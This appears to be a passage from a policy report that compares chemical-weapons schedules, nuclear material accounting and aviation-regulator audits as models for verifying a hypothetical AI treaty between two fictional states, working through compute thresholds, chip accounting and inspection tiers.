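If every rule were adopted in full, designation and inherited status could together cover almost any AI company and many of its customers, and testers would again face the thousands of harmless models that the filter was meant to screen out. Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger only light duties applies here too. Suspicion that Wren learned from Heron, or a high score on a public test, justifies a few days of testing, but a ban should wait for the results.

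## The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules as a model of graded inspection

Inspectors of the chemical industry also have far more harmless sites to check than they can visit. In 2015, when the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection, more than 80 countries had plants it could inspect, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015). Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 of these inspections a year, and it planned 200 in both 2024 and 2025. It uses three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to look. Plants that make the most dangerous chemicals must declare even small amounts and face the closest inspection.

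### A ban by purpose, inspection by list

A rule called the general purpose criterion, rather than the schedules, determines what is illegal. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals through its chemical effect on the body. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

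The schedules only identify the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Under the treaty, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water companies and factories need so much of it, but the convention still forbids its use as a weapon. Armies used it that way in the First World War, and OPCW investigators found that Syrian forces did so a century later. A newly invented nerve agent would also be illegal as a weapon from the start, without having to be added to a schedule.

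The reference to types and quantities matters because inspectors cannot see intentions. If a small factory holds a hundred years' supply of a mustard gas ingredient, its owner needs to explain the quantity, whatever he says about his plans.

### What each schedule requires

Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have little or no other use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection. It must make most of them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, according to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the convention's detailed inspection rules. The state must describe a new facility to the OPCW 180 days before it opens, and the OPCW then monitors it through visits and permanent instruments.

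Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. Inspectors visit these plants mainly to confirm that they are not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

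| Class | Examples | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows inspection | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Any amount at the state's main facility; 100 g at a research laboratory | Same | 24 hours (72 for the first visit) | No fixed limit |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
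| Schedule 2 | Other toxic chemicals, such as amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

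NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, notes that the inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The OPCW therefore knows about many plants that it has no right to inspect routinely.

The rules also limit how often inspectors may come. Each year, a country can receive three inspections for Schedule 3 and the fourth class combined, plus one for every 20 sites it has declared in them, up to a maximum of 20 inspections, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. In a country with 1,000 such sites, the average site would be inspected at most once every 50 years. Industry probably would not have accepted many more inspections, but a firm that wanted to cheat in these classes would have little to fear from routine ones.

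### One factory's year

Suppose a factory in Arden makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, well above both thresholds. Ink makers use this liquid as a solvent, but it can also be used to make mustard gas.

At least 60 days before the year begins, Arden tells the OPCW how much it expects the factory to make and when. Britain collects the same forecast from its own firms, as the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) explains. Within 90 days after the year ends, Arden reports what the factory made. The declarations also name the building, give its capacity and say whether the product goes to other companies, to traders or abroad. Any export must go to another member of the convention. An ink maker that uses more than a tonne a year is also declared, so the OPCW can compare the buyer's figures with the seller's.

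The first inspection comes at an unpredictable time within a year of the first declaration. The inspectors look at the storage tanks, pipes, waste equipment and the outside of the reaction vessels. They read the records and take samples to check for undeclared listed chemicals. If the factory made 40 tonnes, sold 37 and has one left in its tanks, they will ask where the other two went. Arden and the OPCW then usually sign an agreement on how often inspectors will return and what they may see. According to FAS, inspectors can make no more than two routine visits a year.

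If the factory cuts production to eight tonnes, it remains open to inspection for another three years, because the rules cover production in any of the previous three calendar years. A compute threshold that applies to each training run separately doesn't take earlier runs into account. An AI company could cross it once, learn what it needed to, and then avoid inspection by keeping every later run just below it. A treaty could prevent this by keeping the company open to inspection for several years after any run above the threshold.

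### Inspection on demand

Routine inspectors visit only the plants that states have declared, but any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters vote of its members.

The state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It may dispute the site's boundaries, but must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Until then, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. Once they are inside, the state may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, log off its computers and negotiate which rooms they enter. It must make every reasonable effort to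 show by other means that whatever it has hidden is harmless.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments have accused each other of violations without requesting one, as Cuba did over the American base at Guantánamo Bay. They may hold back partly because a request has to include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, the council also considers whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection and should pay some of the costs. Some officials and analysts warned early on that this right would lose its credibility if nobody used it. It may still deter some cheating, but there is no good way to measure how much.

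Boreal would face the same dilemma if one of its agents reported that Arden's intelligence service had a secret copy of Heron. An AI treaty could make requests less awkward by giving each state a few inspections a year that need no justification. Boreal could then use one on the suspicious site without revealing why.

### Stockpiles, Novichok and Syria

The convention's greatest achievement is the destruction of the stockpiles that states declared. On 7 July 2023, an American plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin. By then, eight states had destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents under the convention, according to NACWC. But the graded inspection of industry contributed little to this, because the states had declared the weapons themselves and inspectors watched their destruction.

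The Novichok case is more relevant to an AI treaty. The Soviet Union developed this group of nerve agents late in the Cold War, and a Russian chemist disclosed them in the early 1990s, but the original schedules left them out. In March 2018, attackers used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents and some other compounds to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Five years later, many members still had not added these chemicals to their own laws.

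Inspectors had long known that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not find what was missing until the government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let them in. Between March 2025 and March 2026, OPCW staff visited 20 locations, took 19 samples, interviewed experts from the old weapons programme and received 34 sealed boxes of documents. In May 2026 a team found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014.

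*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends the convention as a model for AI and argues that it works even where producers can easily hide what they are doing. Syria is strong evidence against that claim. The inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was wrong, but they found the weapons only once a government wanted them to.

### An AI version of the schedules

The following tiers illustrate how a treaty could grade AI inspections in the same way. No published proposal contains this scheme. The last column shows which parts come from existing law, company policy or earlier proposals.

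| Tier | What it covers | Duties and checks | What is borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, like Schedule 1 | Any model that can break into many well-defended critical systems without human help | Approved sites only; permanent monitoring; 24 hours' notice of a visit | The capability level, from OpenAI's "Critical" category |
| 2, like Schedule 2 | Training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | Declaration 60 days ahead; a full capability evaluation; 48 hours' notice | The threshold, from the EU's AI Act |
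| 3, like Schedule 3 | Training runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP | Declaration; a full evaluation of one model in five, chosen at random | Only the figure of 10²⁴, which is a ban in the MIRI agreement |
| 4, like other plants | Data centres with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents | Yearly list of sites; a few random visits at 120 hours' notice | Chip counts and site visits, from several proposals; the size is invented |

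A data centre with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have a list of nearly all the known places where a tier 3 run could happen quickly.

Heron, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would start in tier 2. If the tests showed that it could break into well-defended systems on its own, it would move to tier 1, and the company would have to keep it at approved sites. Wren, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would now fall into tier 3 and have a one in five chance of a full evaluation. If a company trained five such models, testers would have about a two in three chance of examining at least one.

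That is an improvement on a single threshold, which left Wren untested. It also requires less testing than lowering the threshold to 10²⁴, because testers would evaluate only a fifth of the additional models. But random selection is much better at discouraging a company that releases many models than at stopping one dangerous release. If Wren could help someone start an epidemic, a four in five chance of missing it would be unacceptable.

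The chemical model fits the fourth tier best because chips, like reaction vessels, have owners and physical locations, and an inspector can count them. It fits the first tier least well because that tier has to control the AI model itself.

### Where chemicals and models differ

Sarin is as poisonous now as it was when it was discovered in 1938, and anyone who knows its formula can tell that it belongs in Schedule 1 before making any. But people can tell whether an AI model belongs in tier 1 only after it has been built and tested, and its tier may change as tools and defences improve.

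A single entry in the schedules can also cover a family of related chemicals. The entry for sarin includes every compound with the same basic structure and certain variable parts, so a chemist can't evade it by slightly changing the molecule. An inspector needs only a sample to tell whether a chemical belongs to the family, but nobody can yet identify a family of dangerous models from their parameters. The rule of inherited status comes closest, though it depends on company records.

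Copying is a more serious problem. When the factory in Arden sells a tonne of thiodiglycol, it has a tonne less in its tanks, so missing material shows up in its accounts. If someone copies Heron, the company still has the original, and its records may show nothing wrong. A limit on quantity, like the one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that each state may hold, would do little to control models, since anyone with one copy can make more.

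This also weakens challenge inspections. With 12 hours' notice and up to 108 hours' delay, a state can have five days before inspectors enter a site. A chemical weapons plant may be hard to clean in that time, and a data centre with 8,000 chips would be hard to move. But at one byte for each of its 100 billion parameters, Heron would fit on a memory card, and an employee could walk out with it because the convention's rules do not allow inspectors to search people as they leave a site. The state could also use its right to log off computers, which protects unrelated secrets during a chemical inspection, to hide what AI inspectors came to see. An AI treaty would need to seal the site's outside network connections and preserve its records within hours, or inspectors could do little more than count the chips.

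States also have more to lose by controlling AI. A one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals hurts almost nobody, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need for more, but the models in tier 1 would often be a company's most valuable. The chemical industry was already large and established when states negotiated the convention, and its firms knew what they made and how much they sold. AI companies keep records of training runs, but the products and methods those records describe can change within months.

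Defenders of the chemical model can reply that the convention never depended on complete lists. Its general purpose criterion already covered Novichok in 2018, before the schedules did, so the Salisbury attack used a prohibited weapon. An AI treaty could likewise forbid anyone to use an AI system to attack hospitals or build biological weapons, whatever the system's tier. The test of types and quantities would also carry over, at least for hardware. If a hospital group that runs a few diagnostic models bought 8,000 H100s, that quantity would not fit its stated purpose, and inspectors could ask why it bought them.

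This is a good answer to the complaint that lists leave legal gaps, but it does little for verification. Before 2020, a laboratory that made a Novichok agent did not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical. In a challenge inspection, the convention lets a state restrict the analysis of samples to listed chemicals, so inspectors could have taken a sample of Novichok without identifying it. AI testers who checked only for an agreed set of abilities could similarly miss a new one, so they would need permission to look for dangers the treaty does not name.

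The other reply is that members can amend the lists through the convention's simplified procedure. The Executive Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, members then have 90 days to object, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days later. The process takes about a year if nobody objects, and disputes go to a vote of all members. A year is reasonable for nerve agents but too slow for AI, because algorithms improve so quickly.

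An AI treaty could keep the convention's simplified procedure but shorten it to a few weeks, at least for changes that add a model to a stricter tier. It could also exclude the rules on challenge inspections from that procedure, as the convention does. The convention's members can change those rules only by a formal amendment, which any one of them can block. Arden and Boreal could then update the tiers often without renegotiating the inspectors' right of access each time.

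## National authorities and the accounting of computing power

International inspectors may visit a site for only a few days a year, so they rely on records for the rest of the year. In most treaties, the state under inspection keeps those records. The OPCW learns about chemical plants from national authorities, and an AI treaty body would probably learn about chips and training runs from authorities like Arden's. Nuclear inspectors have the most developed method of checking a state's records, and it works much like a stocktake in a shop.

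### How a state accounts for nuclear material

States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to bombs. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, requires each state to run its own accounting system. The state divides its plants into "material balance areas", where it can measure all the nuclear material that enters or leaves. Operators record what enters, leaves and remains, and keep the records for at least five years. The state reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month, and a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktake.

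The IAEA then checks the state's findings. Its inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, take their own measurements, test the instruments and attach seals. They are supposed to make full use of the state's work and avoid repeating it. They may spend an average of at most 50 person-days a year on routine inspections of each reactor, and they ordinarily see only the records and agreed points in the plant. If one step of a process is a commercial secret, the state can ask for a separate balance area around it, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying what happens inside. Owners of data centres would probably want a similar arrangement.

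For each area and period, the inspectors calculate how much material is missing:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant in Arden that handles plutonium reports these figures for one year. The standard error shows how far each measurement is typically off.

| Entry | Plutonium | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 kg | 2 kg |
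| Receipts | 800 kg | 4 kg |
| Removals | 790 kg | 1 kg |
| Closing stock | 207 kg | 2 kg |

The material unaccounted for is 200 + 800 − 790 − 207 = 3 kg. If the four errors are independent, the standard error of the result is √(2² + 4² + 1² + 2²) = 5 kg. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −7 kg to 13 kg, where a negative figure would mean the plant has more plutonium than its books show.

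The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kg, roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. The plant's balance is consistent with honesty, but also with the loss of that much plutonium. If inspectors investigated only when more than 10 kg appeared to be missing, to avoid constant false alarms, they would miss an 8 kg theft about two times in three.

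The problem is worse at larger plants. A plant that received ten times as much plutonium and measured it with the same percentage accuracy would have an error of 40 kg on its receipts alone, or five significant quantities. Some of the discrepancy always has an innocent cause, because plutonium sticks to pipes and equipment where it is hard to measure. A state can use this to pass off a theft as measurement error, which the glossary lists as a known method of concealment. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, which can reveal that someone moved material even if the accounts don't show it.

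### Who keeps the books

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must also have a national authority, but its accounting role is smaller. It collects declarations from companies, passes them to the OPCW and deals with inspectors. It does not have to calculate a measured balance with a margin of error. In the earlier example of the thiodiglycol factory, the international inspectors, not Arden's authority, worked out that two tonnes were missing.

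In the European Union, a regional body, the European Commission, does much of the nuclear accounting. Under the Euratom Treaty, plant operators report to the Commission, which sends its own inspectors and reports to the IAEA. The people who check a French plant's records therefore do not work for the French government. This independence is an advantage, but it depends on a shared Commission and shared courts, which Arden and Boreal do not have. The two rivals could still set up a joint accounting office with staff from both.

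INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA consider the quality of a state's system of accounting for nuclear material when it decides how much to inspect. The agency considers whether plant operators are independent of that system, whether reports arrive on time and whether they match the inspectors' own measurements. An AI treaty could include a similar provision. If Arden's authority employed engineers on loan from the company that trained Heron, or took orders from the intelligence service, Boreal would have good reason to ask for more inspections.

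However, these rules were written for states without nuclear weapons, and Arden and Boreal are more like the states that have them. The UK government (2018) accepts nuclear safeguards voluntarily, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". Under agreements of this kind, the IAEA can choose sites to inspect only from a list that the state offers. Full nuclear accounting has therefore never applied to the governments in the position that the United States and China would have in an AI treaty.

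Even states without nuclear weapons can withdraw material from inspection for permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors, as long as they tell the IAEA how much they are withdrawing. A similar exemption for chips would be very generous. If Arden withdrew 50,000 H100s for its armed forces and ran them at 40% of full speed for a year, the chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train Heron 30 times.

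### Counting chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. The IAEA distinguishes separate items, such as fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powders and liquids. Chips are items, so inspectors can identify and count them. Suppose Arden starts the year with 900,000 H100-equivalents, buys or makes 250,000, and exports or scraps 50,000. It should have 1,100,000 at the end. If it has only 1,097,000, it cannot attribute the missing 3,000 to residue in pipes, as a plutonium plant could.

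Inspectors could check a sample of chips instead of counting them all. If they asked to see 1,000 chips picked at random from the registry, they would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. The search is worthwhile because 3,000 H100s running for a year at 40% of full speed could train a model with nearly twice the compute used for Heron.

Other states can also check the receipts without relying on Arden. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of dual-use nuclear equipment on the international control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Boreal could compare the chipmakers' sales with Arden's reported purchases. This check would be much weaker if Arden built its own chip factories, because Arden would then supply both sets of figures.

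A chip count does not show what the chips did, so the authority would have to account for chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip's capacity for one hour, and a million chips provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. The UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that states could verify in 2025 or soon afterwards. States could plausibly verify the amount, but the allocation has turned out to be harder to verify.

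### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed plan for this kind of accounting comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *Plan A*. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would confirm that the computing they can see matches the reported division, and that the company is not using other computers they cannot see. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs both checks, because a company could otherwise obey the rules on some of its chips and break them on the rest.

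A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how this accounting would work. A company would record every job on its chips in a database, with the chip type, the time and the hours used. For research jobs, it would also record the person responsible, the code, the data and any further jobs the research job started. For jobs that run a finished model, it would record which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results would later help train another model. It would also keep the conversation itself, unless the customer's contract forbade this.

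The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into categories using AI and human reviewers. The most important category is capabilities research, which covers experimenting with better algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and any internal use of AI that supports this work. Research that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research, so a company could not avoid a limit by citing a safety benefit.

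The company might publish the totals every two weeks. Each report would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would choose these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to appear. Dean and Larsen would eventually like the figures to appear in financial reports or a similar document, so that executives could face real penalties for reporting false figures.

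Larsen and Dean do not think the basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. That figure is an estimate, and they say they published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

### A balance for Arden's million chips

Suppose Arden's authority adds up the disclosures from every company in the country and reports the following split for a fleet of a million H100-equivalents. The shares are close to those in Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has deliberately slowed its research.

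| Use | Share of the year's chip-hours | Equivalent number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 51% | 510,000 |
| Capabilities research | 20% | 200,000 |
| Other research | 11% | 110,000 |
| Monitoring for misuse | 11% | 110,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 70,000 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000,000 |

The books balance exactly. But if 6% of all the chip-hours could be in the wrong row, that is as much computing as 60,000 chips do in a year. At 40% of full speed, those chips could perform:

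60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is 38 times the compute that trained Heron and about 76 times the treaty's scrutiny threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Reporting every two weeks would not be enough, because the same 60,000 chips could perform 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations between reports. Arden's authority would need an error below 0.1% to rule out a single hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the year from the totals alone. As with plutonium, the error grows with the size of the operation, while the amount that must be detected stays the same.

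The disclosures are much better suited to a rule that limits the share of computing a company spends on capabilities research. Suppose Arden had promised to cut that share from 66%, the figure in Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has not slowed down, to 20%. With an error of 6 percentage points, the true share might be 26%, but Boreal could still be confident that Arden had made a large cut. The AI Futures Project designed the disclosures to verify this kind of slowdown, so it would be unfair to fault them for missing individual runs, but a treaty with a compute threshold should not rely on them to detect those runs.

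A hidden run is also easier to find than the calculation suggests, because it is concentrated in one project. If Arden had disguised Heron's training as "other research", it would have taken up 8,000 of the 110,000 chips in that category. A random choice of 30 projects, weighted by size, would have about a 90% chance of including it in any one fortnight, and the training lasted five fortnights. To recognise the project as training despite its description, the auditors would then need its code and data, or independent evidence from the hardware checks described earlier.

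### Where the method breaks down

Nuclear inspectors who doubt a plant's records can return and weigh the plutonium, so an error in last year's count may be found at the next stocktake. Past computing use cannot be measured again, because a chip looks the same whatever it has computed. Inspectors must rely on evidence collected at the time, such as logs, power readings and saved copies of the model. A false entry for last year's chip-hours may therefore never be discovered.

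The balance itself also provides less evidence than it does for plutonium, where a theft leaves a shortage in the books unless the thief also falsifies a measurement. Hiding a training run does not change the total number of chip-hours, so a dishonest operator only has to move them to another row. "Idle" is the easiest row to check because a working chip uses far more electricity than an idle one. Belfield also describes a proposal to send random chips a mathematical challenge that they can answer in time only if they are not busy with something else. "Serving customers" is harder to check because the chips really are working, often on private conversations that auditors may not read.

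Honest work is also difficult to sort into categories. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, but they think this matters little as long as nobody can make large gains under another label. Yet an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. The company's own staff usually classify the work first, and they have an incentive to be lenient when a treaty limits only one category. Dean and Larsen warn that this leniency can occur without deliberate deception, and that work can also move to outside computers that the company's records do not cover.

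Even the unit of account is open to dispute. If Arden counts a new chip as two H100s and Boreal counts it as two and a half, Arden's total for a building full of them will be 20% lower than Boreal's. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that such technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws with compute thresholds. They propose standards that would be harder to game and would apply consistently across companies and countries. The standards should also avoid discouraging safety work, as they might if every additional safety test pushed a company closer to a limit.

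Monthly accounts would also rarely arrive in time to stop a violation, though they could help punish one. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Under the nuclear timetable, Arden would have up to 30 days after the end of the month to report them.

All these weaknesses are more serious if the state itself wants to cheat. A company that lies to Arden's authority risks detection by officials who can search its offices. If the authority is part of the deception, those officials can supply false logs and coach witnesses. Some technical checks also depend on the operator's honesty. Kimpson's power monitor, for example, needs an honest recording of permitted work.

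### Iraq's books before 1991

Iraq is the best-known case of a state that kept its own nuclear accounts while violating the rules. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1969 and had a safeguards agreement. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), inspectors visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year, and the declared buildings there took up little more than a quarter of the site.

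After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far stronger powers in Iraq. The first team soon located most of the nuclear material that had been under safeguards, so the accounts of this material proved largely reliable. Iraqi staff had moved some of the fuel during the bombing and buried it in farmland, and they readily showed inspectors where it was.

But the accounts left out most of the programme. Iraq had been working on three ways to enrich uranium and on the design of a weapon. It also had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some extracted while making fertiliser. Iraq described a site called Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but inspectors noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. The site turned out to be an enrichment plant, which even precise accounting at Tuwaitha could not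 have revealed.

The declared material was not safe from diversion either. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998), Iraq began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in 1990 and planned to use its safeguarded uranium to build one or two bombs. The IAEA estimated that a state with everything prepared could turn highly enriched uranium from used reactor fuel into bomb components in one to three months. Iraq could have taken the fuel just after one inspection and made the components before the next.

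INFCIRC/153 allowed special inspections beyond the agreed points. The IAEA could seek one if it thought a state's information was inadequate, but it had to consult the state and get its agreement, and any dispute went to the IAEA's governing board. Inspectors also needed a reason to suspect a site that was missing from the state's records. Boreal would face the same problem if Arden kept a secret data centre out of its chip registry.

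### What the Additional Protocol changed

According to an IAEA booklet, the system focused mainly on what states declared until the discovery in Iraq. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and this programme led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more than its stock of nuclear material, including its uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment, and inspectors can visit more places.

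The IAEA now draws its most reassuring conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use, only for states that have accepted the protocol. To reach it, the agency must find no sign of diverted material, undeclared production at known sites, or undeclared nuclear activity anywhere in the country. It first reached this conclusion in 1999. States that qualify may receive fewer routine checks at some plants, which gives them a practical reason to cooperate.

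A similar protocol for AI would require Arden to report on what a secret data centre needs. This might include purchases of fast memory and chipmaking machines, large new electricity connections and orders for industrial cooling equipment. The authority would compare these reports with its chip registry, and inspectors could visit any building that, like Tarmiya, seemed to use more power than its stated purpose required. Inspectors would learn more from such a visit than from another audit of chip-hours at a data centre Arden had already declared.

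The protocol gives inspectors less power than they had in Iraq, and even there they met resistance. Iraqi officials kept one team out of a military camp for three days, by which time the equipment it wanted to see had gone. Inspectors later arrived at another camp without warning and photographed the equipment on nearly a hundred lorries. In a training video from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a participant in the Iraq inspections says that no state would accept such rights in an ordinary treaty and that a country would have to be forced to agree, for instance after losing a war. Arden and Boreal would be negotiating as equals, so their inspectors would probably have to work with something closer to the Additional Protocol.

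## Audits of national AI regulators on the aviation and money-laundering models

Boreal could also audit Arden's AI regulator instead of inspecting Arden's companies. International bodies already audit how well governments oversee their airlines and airports, and they examine governments' controls on money laundering. Most governments accept these checks in peacetime, unlike the inspections in Iraq.

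### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states. Countries with experienced AI regulators would first help others set up similar agencies and agree on minimum standards. The organization would then judge whether each state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Members would restrict AI-related trade with any state that failed.

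One possible standard would require each state to issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to train or release a model above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies that train such models would need the second, which would depend on their security and their record of following the rules. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

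Under this scheme, Arden's own institute would test Heron, and foreign auditors would assess only the institute. Trager and colleagues see this as a major advantage, because an international inspector who studied a leading company closely enough to judge its safety could also learn its methods.

Under the trade penalties, members would refuse AI products whose supply chains included an uncertified state, and would not sell chips, models or other inputs to that state. Belfield proposes a narrower penalty, under which only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips.

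In a stronger version, a state could get its certificate only if it wrote these trade restrictions into its own law. Governments often leave it to others to punish violators, because doing so is costly. Under this version the penalty would apply automatically, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that other members might abandon the automatic penalties if a member with a large market left.

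States with big AI industries would join to keep their foreign customers and hold competitors to the same rules. Smaller states would get access to AI technology. They could also ask the organization to monitor their companies, which would be cheaper than building their own technical agency.

The proposal covers only civilian AI because Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer. They also warn that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation, and that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. Some standards would depend on secret information. To set a good compute threshold, for example, the organization might need to know how efficient the best training methods are, which leading companies and their governments would be reluctant to disclose.

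### How ICAO audits an aviation regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards and audits the national authorities that license pilots, certify airlines and inspect airports. It does not audit the airlines themselves. From 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, auditors used a set of 790 questions, each about one of eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system. If auditors cannot get enough evidence that a state complies, they record a deficiency, so the burden of proof is on the state.

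The state's score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is:

Score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

If 700 questions apply to a country and the auditors are satisfied with its answers to 490 of them, the country scores 70%. A missing procedure can lower the score as much as a missing inspector, so ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

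The table gives the average scores of 159 states. The AI counterparts are illustrations and do not come from any published proposal.

| Critical element | Possible AI counterpart | Aviation score, 2014 | Aviation score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | A law that gives officials access to models and data centres | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Detailed regulations | Thresholds, test requirements and reporting rules | 65.8% | 74.9% |
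| 3. A functioning authority | An AI safety institute with its own budget | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | Testers who can bring out a model's full abilities | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Agreed test procedures and secure computers | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and approval | Decisions on training and release | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Repeat tests and visits to data centres | 58.6% | 63.1% |
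| 8. Resolution of safety problems | Orders, penalties and proof of repair | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Anyone can compare countries' scores on ICAO's *USOAP Results* page, but ICAO itself imposes no trade penalty for a low score. Its most urgent warning is a "significant safety concern", which ICAO defines as a state letting a licence holder keep operating below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO shares the details with all its members, and each decides how to respond. Zimbabwe resolved such a concern about its air navigation services in August 2026, according to ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026).

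Audits are infrequent. ICAO carried out almost 100 activities of all kinds in the three years to 2024, or about one per member every six years. States asked to postpone ten of them. Between visits, ICAO can demand documents and record a deficiency if the state does not answer properly.

### Penalties that airlines feel

The United States makes ICAO's standards a condition of market access. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses the regulators of countries whose airlines fly or want to fly to the United States, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. The FAA's *Latvia Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2023) explains that a Category 1 country meets the standards, and its airlines can serve the United States and sell seats jointly with American airlines without limitation. A Category 2 country does not meet them, for example because its regulator lacks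 trained staff or does not keep checking airlines after certifying them.

Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level under closer surveillance, but may not expand. Airlines that do not yet fly there may not start. Both groups may, however, offer new services using aircraft and crew hired from an approved carrier.

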